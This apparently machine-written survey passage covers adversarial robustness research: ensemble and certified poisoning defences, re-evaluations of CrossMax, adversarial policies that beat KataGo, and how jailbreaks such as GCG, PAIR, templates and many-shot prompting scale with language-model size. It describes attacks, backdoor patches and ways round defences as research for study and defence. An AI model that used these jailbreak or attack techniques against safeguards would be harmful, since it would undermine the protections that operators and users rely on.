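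ADP's designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. Tramèr and co-workers noticed that the attacks behind this figure had run for only ten small steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. After a few repeats, accuracy was 0%. The first evaluation had overestimated ADP's accuracy under attack because it stopped too early, not because ADP had a special mechanism for hiding gradients.

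Another approach trains each network on a different task. In an error-correcting design, every class has its own row of zeros and ones, and each network learns to predict one position in the row. The system chooses the class whose row is closest to the networks' outputs, so it should still choose correctly when a few digits are wrong. A paper on one such design reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be genuine, because an attacker allowed changes that large can turn every image plain grey. Tramèr and co-workers removed some numerically unstable steps from the gradient calculation and brought accuracy at ε = 0.031 below 5%.

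Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, revisited the idea with better network designs. They found that these combinations were more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ones, and that adversarial training improved them further. They acknowledged that most defences built on combined models remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

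*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains the members of an ensemble directly on one another's weaknesses. For example, the method slightly alters a photograph of a cat until one member's internal features resemble those it produces for a dog. The other members then train on the altered photograph with the label "cat", so they learn not to rely on the patterns that misled the first. The members take turns, and the system keeps all of them, whereas ensemble adversarial training ends with a single model.

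This nearly eliminated transfer between members. Only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member of a three-network DVERGE model fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. The combined model resisted attacks built on outside substitutes better than earlier methods did, and adding members made it more resistant. But Yang and colleagues describe its robustness to white-box attacks as "still quite low". Each member keeps its own weaknesses, and an attacker with a large enough attack budget can exploit several at once. Adding adversarial training helped, but the combination was less robust to larger white-box attacks than adversarial training alone.

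*TRS* (2021) proves that transfer between members is low when their gradients point in different directions and the models are smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly. Different gradients alone are not enough because a gradient describes the loss at only one point. If it changes quickly nearby, two models whose gradients differ at the original image may still share a weakness a short distance away. The paper's training method, also called TRS, therefore encourages both properties. It beat six other methods in its designers' tests but did badly in a later comparison.

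### Theory and a common test

That comparison comes from Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, who also tried to prove that combining models helps. Their theorem concerns "ambiguous pairs", pairs of inputs that are close together but have different labels. Adversarial training makes such pairs harder to separate because it flattens the loss around each input. Deng and Mu proved that, on average, two combined networks make fewer errors on these pairs than one network, provided the networks are already reasonably good on the pairs and their loss does not curve too sharply.

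The theorem covers only two plain multilayer networks, and Deng and Mu say they are still working on larger numbers of networks and other designs. It counts errors on a fixed set of inputs and does not consider an attacker who searches for an input that fools both networks. It therefore gives a reason to expect fewer mistakes on hard cases, but no bound on what a joint attack can achieve.

Deng and Mu built combined models from eight small ResNet-20 networks and attacked them with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. When the members' outputs were averaged, TRS kept 9.1% accuracy, while five other methods, including ADP and DVERGE, kept 32.7% to 39.2%. The members appear to have been adversarially trained, which would explain why ADP did so much better here than against the attack by Tramèr and co-workers.

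The rule for combining outputs mattered a lot. GAL, one of the methods, fell from 36.8% to 9.3% when the system used the highest probability any member gave to each label, presumably because a single fooled member could decide the answer.

Deng and Mu's addition attacks the whole combined model during training and gives each resulting example mostly to members that already handle it relatively well. It raised ADP from 35.5% to 40.4%, the best result in the comparison, but DVERGE only from 39.2% to 39.5%. The single ResNet-18 that Pan trained with one-step attacks scored 50.45% on the same test. A ResNet-18 has several times as many weights as eight ResNet-20s together, so this isn't a fair test of combining models, but it shows that a designer may do better to use the computing power for one larger network.

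### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, a combined model appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from the observation that an attack on a network's final answer leaves its earlier layers mostly unaffected. If an attack makes a dog look like a car to the last layer, a simple classifier attached to a middle layer usually still reports a dog. One network can therefore supply many members. The defence has three parts:

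1. It makes copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, and adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. The network processes all the copies together.
2. Classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each score every label.
3. A rule called CrossMax merges the scores in a way that limits the influence of any one classifier.

CrossMax first subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of its scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score from all the scores for that label. It then takes the median score for each label, or the third highest when the classifiers come from layers of one network. Suppose three separate models score "cat" and "dog" at (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20), and the third model has been fooled. The plain averages are 3 for cat and 8.7 for dog, so averaging gives the wrong answer, dog. After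 CrossMax's first subtraction, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). The second subtraction changes nothing because each label's highest score is already zero. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so CrossMax answers cat.

In a separate test with ten ordinary networks, averaging their scores or taking the plain median left almost no accuracy at ε = 8/255, so these two methods added very little robustness.

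The full defence combined three of these networks. Under AutoAttack it kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the leading adversarially trained networks. Light adversarial training raised its accuracy to 78.1% and 51.3%, which would have been records. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so their margin of error was several points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also noted that attacks on their model changed images in ways that people could recognise as features of the target label. Truly robust networks often have this property, so it seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

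In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) still found gradient masking. The loss changed so erratically around an image that a gradient search kept getting stuck, largely because of the random noise. To check the original attack, they also retrained the model's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images.

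Their own attack used known techniques. The most important was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, build adversarial examples against that version, and use them against the real defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at ε = 8/255. From PGD onwards, each row adds to the one above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
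| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built against the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, other step counts and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These results are for a smaller model trained with the public code, because the designers had not released the larger ones. The drop on CIFAR-10 therefore starts from 61.8% rather than the 71.9% reported in the original paper. The researchers who showed that AutoAttack was not enough in this case included its creators.

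An earlier version of the re-evaluation, by four of the seven researchers, contained a serious error and reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the allowed change in each round from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach about 16 brightness levels after two rounds and up to 160 after twenty, although the limit was 8. The researchers acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

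Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper budget and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the corrected 13.8%, since the models differed. Fort argued that some of the remaining attacks should not count as failures of the model. He showed a lecture audience attacked pictures of a house and the sea, with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem with attacks on their best network. However, two pictures and a short list of labels are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful attacks had recognisable features.

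The defence is probably more robust than an ordinary network, which has almost no accuracy at this budget. But neither side's later measurements support the original claim that it rivals adversarial training. Nobody outside the original team seems to have been able to test the adversarially trained version, whose weights and training code were not public when Zhang and colleagues did their work.

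### Voting against poisoned data

Against poisoning, a vote can come with a mathematical guarantee. The evasion defences above hope that their members will fail independently, whereas Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how many members one poisoned item can reach:

1. Assign each training item to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the item itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by k.
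2. Train one model on each group, with the items in a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. Let the models vote on each new input.

Adding or removing a training item changes only one group, so it affects only the model trained on that group and changes at most one vote. The rule that assigns an item to a group must not depend on the rest of the dataset, or adding one item could move others between groups.

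Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 for "stop sign". Each vote that moves to the other side narrows the lead of 30 by two. After 14 such changes the count is 26 to 24, and "stop sign" still wins. A fifteenth makes it 25 to 25, and the result depends on the rule for ties. If n₁ is the winner's number of votes and n₂ the runner-up's, the number of changes the result is sure to survive is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

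where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. So no 14 insertions or deletions, however cleverly chosen, can change this answer. Altering an existing item counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered item may land in a different group. The guarantee therefore covers seven altered items.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images are certain to remain correctly classified.

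| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

When 3,000 digit models are each trained on about 20 images, each is wrong half the time, yet their vote is right 93.4% of the time, because mistakes that come from small, separate samples largely cancel out. The method works much less well on CIFAR-10. The 50-model vote tolerates nine changes among the 50,000 training images, but its accuracy is about 25 points below the roughly 95% that ordinary networks reach. Adding models lowers both the accuracy and the number of changes tolerated, because the extra votes don't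 make up for each model being less accurate.

This defence works much better if the attacker can change only labels. Because the images are then trustworthy, each model can learn general visual features from all of them and use only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and at least half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels.

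*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general guarantee by letting each part of the data contribute to several models in a controlled way. Better voting schemes may bring little further gain. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), an unproved conjecture about how much poisoning any method can tolerate would imply that both schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible, provided their models learn as efficiently as possible from small amounts of data.

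None of this protects against inputs altered at the time of use. A poisoned training item reaches only one of the 50 models, but every model processes the new input, so a single altered photograph could change all 50 votes. The guarantee covers whether poisoned training data would change the answer to a given input, not whether that answer is correct, so it can still hold when an attacker has altered the input to make the models answer wrongly.

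Backdoor attacks combine poisoned training data with an altered input, such as an image with a patch added. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting defences cover these attacks only on the assumption that the patch would not work without the poisoned data. A small sticker that has no effect on a cleanly trained model meets this condition, but a patch designed as an adversarial example does not, because it can fool a model without any poisoning.

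## Whether broad, capable models resist attack on their own

When people say that a broad model "generalises well", they can mean any of three different abilities. All three depend on the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calls the error set, E.

- Accuracy on new ordinary inputs depends on how seldom such inputs fall in E.
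- Accuracy under natural change, such as noise or a different camera, depends on how seldom the changed inputs fall in E.
- Accuracy under attack depends on how many inputs have no point of E within the perturbation budget.

A model does well on ordinary and noisy inputs if they rarely fall in E, the set of inputs it gets wrong. To resist an attacker, it also needs E to be far from those inputs. Relying on a broad model for defence assumes that if errors are rare, they are also far away, which is usually false when each input has thousands of dimensions.

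### Rare errors can be very close

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose we add random noise to each value, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The total change then has a typical ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54. Suppose also that the model's decision boundary is flat and that 1% of the noisy copies cross it.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single random number with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The distance to the boundary is therefore

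$$0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23.$$

An attacker who changes the image only in that direction needs a change about 24 times smaller than the typical noise. Spread evenly over the image, that change is about one brightness level per value. As in the earlier linear example, the difference in size comes from the number of inputs. With only three inputs, the typical noise would be smaller than the distance to the boundary.

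Tests on noisy images are also a poor way to confirm that a model is safe. The error rate under this noise would have to fall from 1% to about one in 3.5 million to move the flat boundary out to 0.5, a common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

The boundaries of real networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that for most test images, the distance to the nearest error was close to what a flat boundary would predict. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. The noise typically had a size of 31.4.

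The same relation suggests that natural robustness gives some protection against attack. If a model tolerates twice as much noise at the same error rate, a flat boundary must be twice as far away. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise and adversarial training each improved both noise tolerance and distance to the boundary, though noise training improved tolerance more and adversarial training improved distance more. They recommend testing defences on natural corruptions as well as attacks. Their calculation doesn't cover less random changes to images, such as those in photographs from another country.

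### Whether more data is enough

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require much more data than ordinary accuracy does. This matters for broad models because they learn from far more data than narrow ones.

Their main example is a task with two labels, +1 and −1. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, and each feature equals the label times its own fixed sign, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner has to work out the signs from examples. A simple method is to multiply each training example by its label, average the results, and use the averages as the weights of a linear model.

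With one training example, this model gets 99.99% of new inputs right. Its average margin is 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift every input coordinate against its weight and lower the margin by 20,300, so accuracy falls to almost zero. With ten training examples, much of the noise in the weights averages out and the sum falls to about 15,100. The attacker can then lower the margin by only 7,500, and accuracy under attack is about 99.5%.

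Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs this extra data in their version of the task. For a fixed attack budget, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, while one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

The gap depends on the data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a model can round each one before using it, which undoes any change smaller than 1 and removes the need for extra examples. Rounding also helped on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but not on CIFAR-10.

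In this task, more data makes an ordinary model robust without training it on attacks. That is encouraging for broad models, but results on real images seem less so. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained small networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and measured how accuracy and robustness changed. They distinguished attacks that produce realistic images, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8, from ordinary attacks, which add patterns that no real image would have.

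More data made the networks more accurate and more resistant to the realistic attacks, which are hard ordinary inputs. It barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks unless the networks were adversarially trained, so the experiments give little reason to expect robustness from accuracy alone. Stutz and colleagues nonetheless concluded that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, since better accuracy did not make any given type of network less robust. On their synthetic images of letters, adversarial training matched the accuracy of ordinary training when given 1.5 to 2 times as much data. They also object to the invented task that Tsipras and colleagues used to prove a trade-off, because the attacker in it can change an input's true label.

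*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) approximated training on unlimited data. The remaining errors on ordinary test images were mostly hard cases near the true boundary between classes. Adversarial examples still occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to realistic images removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training on noise had a similar effect. The task was artificial and controlled, so the size of the benefit may differ for photographs.

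### CLIP, a broad image–text model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a good test of whether breadth protects a model from attack. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million images with their captions. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the closest match. It can therefore classify sets of images it wasn't specifically trained on.

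*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) tested CLIP on 16 datasets, including everyday objects, satellite images and tissue samples. The table shows average accuracy under ten steps of PGD. The last three models had extra training on a separate dataset, TinyImageNet.

| Model | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIP with more ordinary training | 55.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
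| CLIP with adversarial training (TeCoA) | 40.3% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| CLIP with adversarial training (FARE) | 51.0% | 20.0% | 1.5% |

A change of one brightness level was enough to defeat CLIP on almost every dataset. On STL10, where its clean accuracy was highest, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 11.0%. Because of CLIP's breadth, adversarial training on one dataset gave some protection on 16 others, but the training lowered average clean accuracy by 10 to 21 points.

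The defence in the paper's title needs no training. It alters an incoming image to move CLIP's internal representation away from its starting point, on the theory that an attack has trapped the image in a bad region. This raised accuracy at 1/255 to 39.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. But the attacker in these tests did not know about the defence, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack may get round it.

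### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for results like these. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all images to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence, and they estimate how many dimensions it has.

To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident that the image is a cat. After collecting many such images, they measure how much the images vary in each independent direction. If λⱼ is the variance in direction j, one estimate of the dimension is

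$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in all others, d = 10. If one of those ten directions has nine times the variance of each of the others, d falls to 3.6, because that direction then accounts for half of the total variance.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set of images confidently assigned to one class had an estimated dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. The estimate for real photographs of any one class was about 10. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network is confident about far more images than a person would be, and nearly all of them look like noise. A set that fills almost the whole space also passes close to every image, which would explain why attacks need only small changes.

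CLIP did no better. Its sets had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". But the researchers required a match score of 0.6, while real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a simple caption, so these sets may contain few real photographs.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had fewer dimensions, though the most robust still had about 250. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer, all from sets with 140 dimensions or fewer.

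This fits the theory, but the sampling method may account for part of the correlation. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. In a fragile network it stops almost at once, so the samples are still nearly pure noise, which varies in every direction. High dimension may therefore be partly another measure of fragility rather than its cause. Salvatore and colleagues do show that the wrongly accepted images are extremely common, and that years of adversarial training have only partly removed them.

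### Superhuman Go programs

CLIP is broad, but people still outperform it on many images, so its failures don't show whether a much more capable system would be safer. The board game Go is a good test because the best programs are far stronger than any person, attackers can only make legal moves, and a program trained against itself has already faced a strong opponent millions of times.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. The second program learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see the weights.

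The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

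Another attacker, trained against the repaired program with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It is not a good player in general, and human amateurs beat it.

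KataGo can also search ahead before each move, and Go programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker still won 97.3% of games against the unrepaired version. The attacker won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, although each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

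Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

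### Three attempts to repair the Go programs

People can learn to avoid the ring attack quickly, so it seemed a modest problem for a superhuman program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. At first 0.08% of practice games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.
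2. The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo.
3. They built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks used in other programs.

The first two defences worked well against the attackers used in training. After each of the nine rounds, for example, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the previous attacker at 256 visits. The table shows how new attackers performed when trained against the finished defences.

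| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ring attack, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | ring attack, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
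| Nine rounds | ring attack, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. KataGo's developer added both December attacks to the training, but a new ring attack still won 56% of games against the May version.

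The defences made attacks harder. The original attacker won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the separate attacker trained against the nine-round defence won only 4% at that level. But attacking still took less computing than defending. That separate attacker used less than 5% of the computing spent on the defended program, and the last attacker in the series used 26%.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that plays only against itself faces too little variety in its opponents. If so, the Go results are stronger evidence about capability than about breadth, because KataGo is extremely capable but narrowly trained. Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Even so, a program can play far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

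### Larger language models

Language models are broad and increasingly capable, and they come in many sizes, so researchers can test whether size alone helps them resist attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They trained most of the models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and attacked them by adding tokens to the input. The comparison was fair because classification has clear right answers and even the small models did most of these tasks well.

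Larger models without safety training were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was more vulnerable than another with a fiftieth as many weights. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

A larger model can also take more computing to attack without being much harder to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing an attacker needs for jailbreaks to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives this amount in trillions of operations for three sizes of Qwen2.5, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets. The template attack puts the request inside one of eight ready-made texts that disguise it.

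| Model size | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, mostly because the largest model has 14 times as many weights, which makes each step take about 14 times as much compute. The attacks that needed little compute still worked nearly every time. GCG was also run for only ten steps, which is very short for this attack, so its lower success rates against the larger models may not hold if an attacker runs it for longer.

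The type of training mattered at least as much as size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four stages of one model, Tulu 3, with 8 billion weights. Jailbreak templates succeeded 100% of the time against the version without instruction training, 50% after training on example answers, 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The last two stages, which the developers added to improve the model, undid much of the resistance it had gained from training on example answers.

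### What size adds to adversarial training and reasoning

The best evidence in favour of large models comes from combining size with adversarial training. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, five rounds of adversarial training reduced attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing overall because each example took more to process.

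Larger models also resisted some unfamiliar attacks better. The training attacks always put the added tokens at the end of the text. When the attacker put them nine-tenths of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put them at the start, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

Howe and colleagues then compared how much computing each side needs. At every model size they tested, if the defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling its own, so the attacker gains if both sides double. But each increase in model size raised the computing the attacker needed relative to the defender, and if this continues, sufficiently large models could take less computing to defend than to attack. This extrapolates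 from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models. The comparison may also understate the defender's position, because training with GCG is much less efficient than training with the embedding attacks used by Xhonneux and colleagues.

Giving a model more computation when it answers may also help. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and co-workers which suggests that this reliably makes language models more robust. Search plays a similar role in Go, where it gave uneven protection. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to ten million visits reduced the original attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. After KataGo had gone through nine rounds of adversarial training, however, going from 512 to 4,096 visits cut another attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. Extra search seems to help most when training has already made the attack less reliable.

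New abilities can also make new attacks possible. Howe and colleagues point to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The attack requires a model that can read long prompts and learn from them, and it often works better on larger models.

Among current commercial models, more capable ones are not always more robust. In the Gray Swan coding tests described earlier, the stronger attacker succeeded far more often against Claude Opus 5 than against Claude Sonnet 5, which ranks below it in Anthropic's range.
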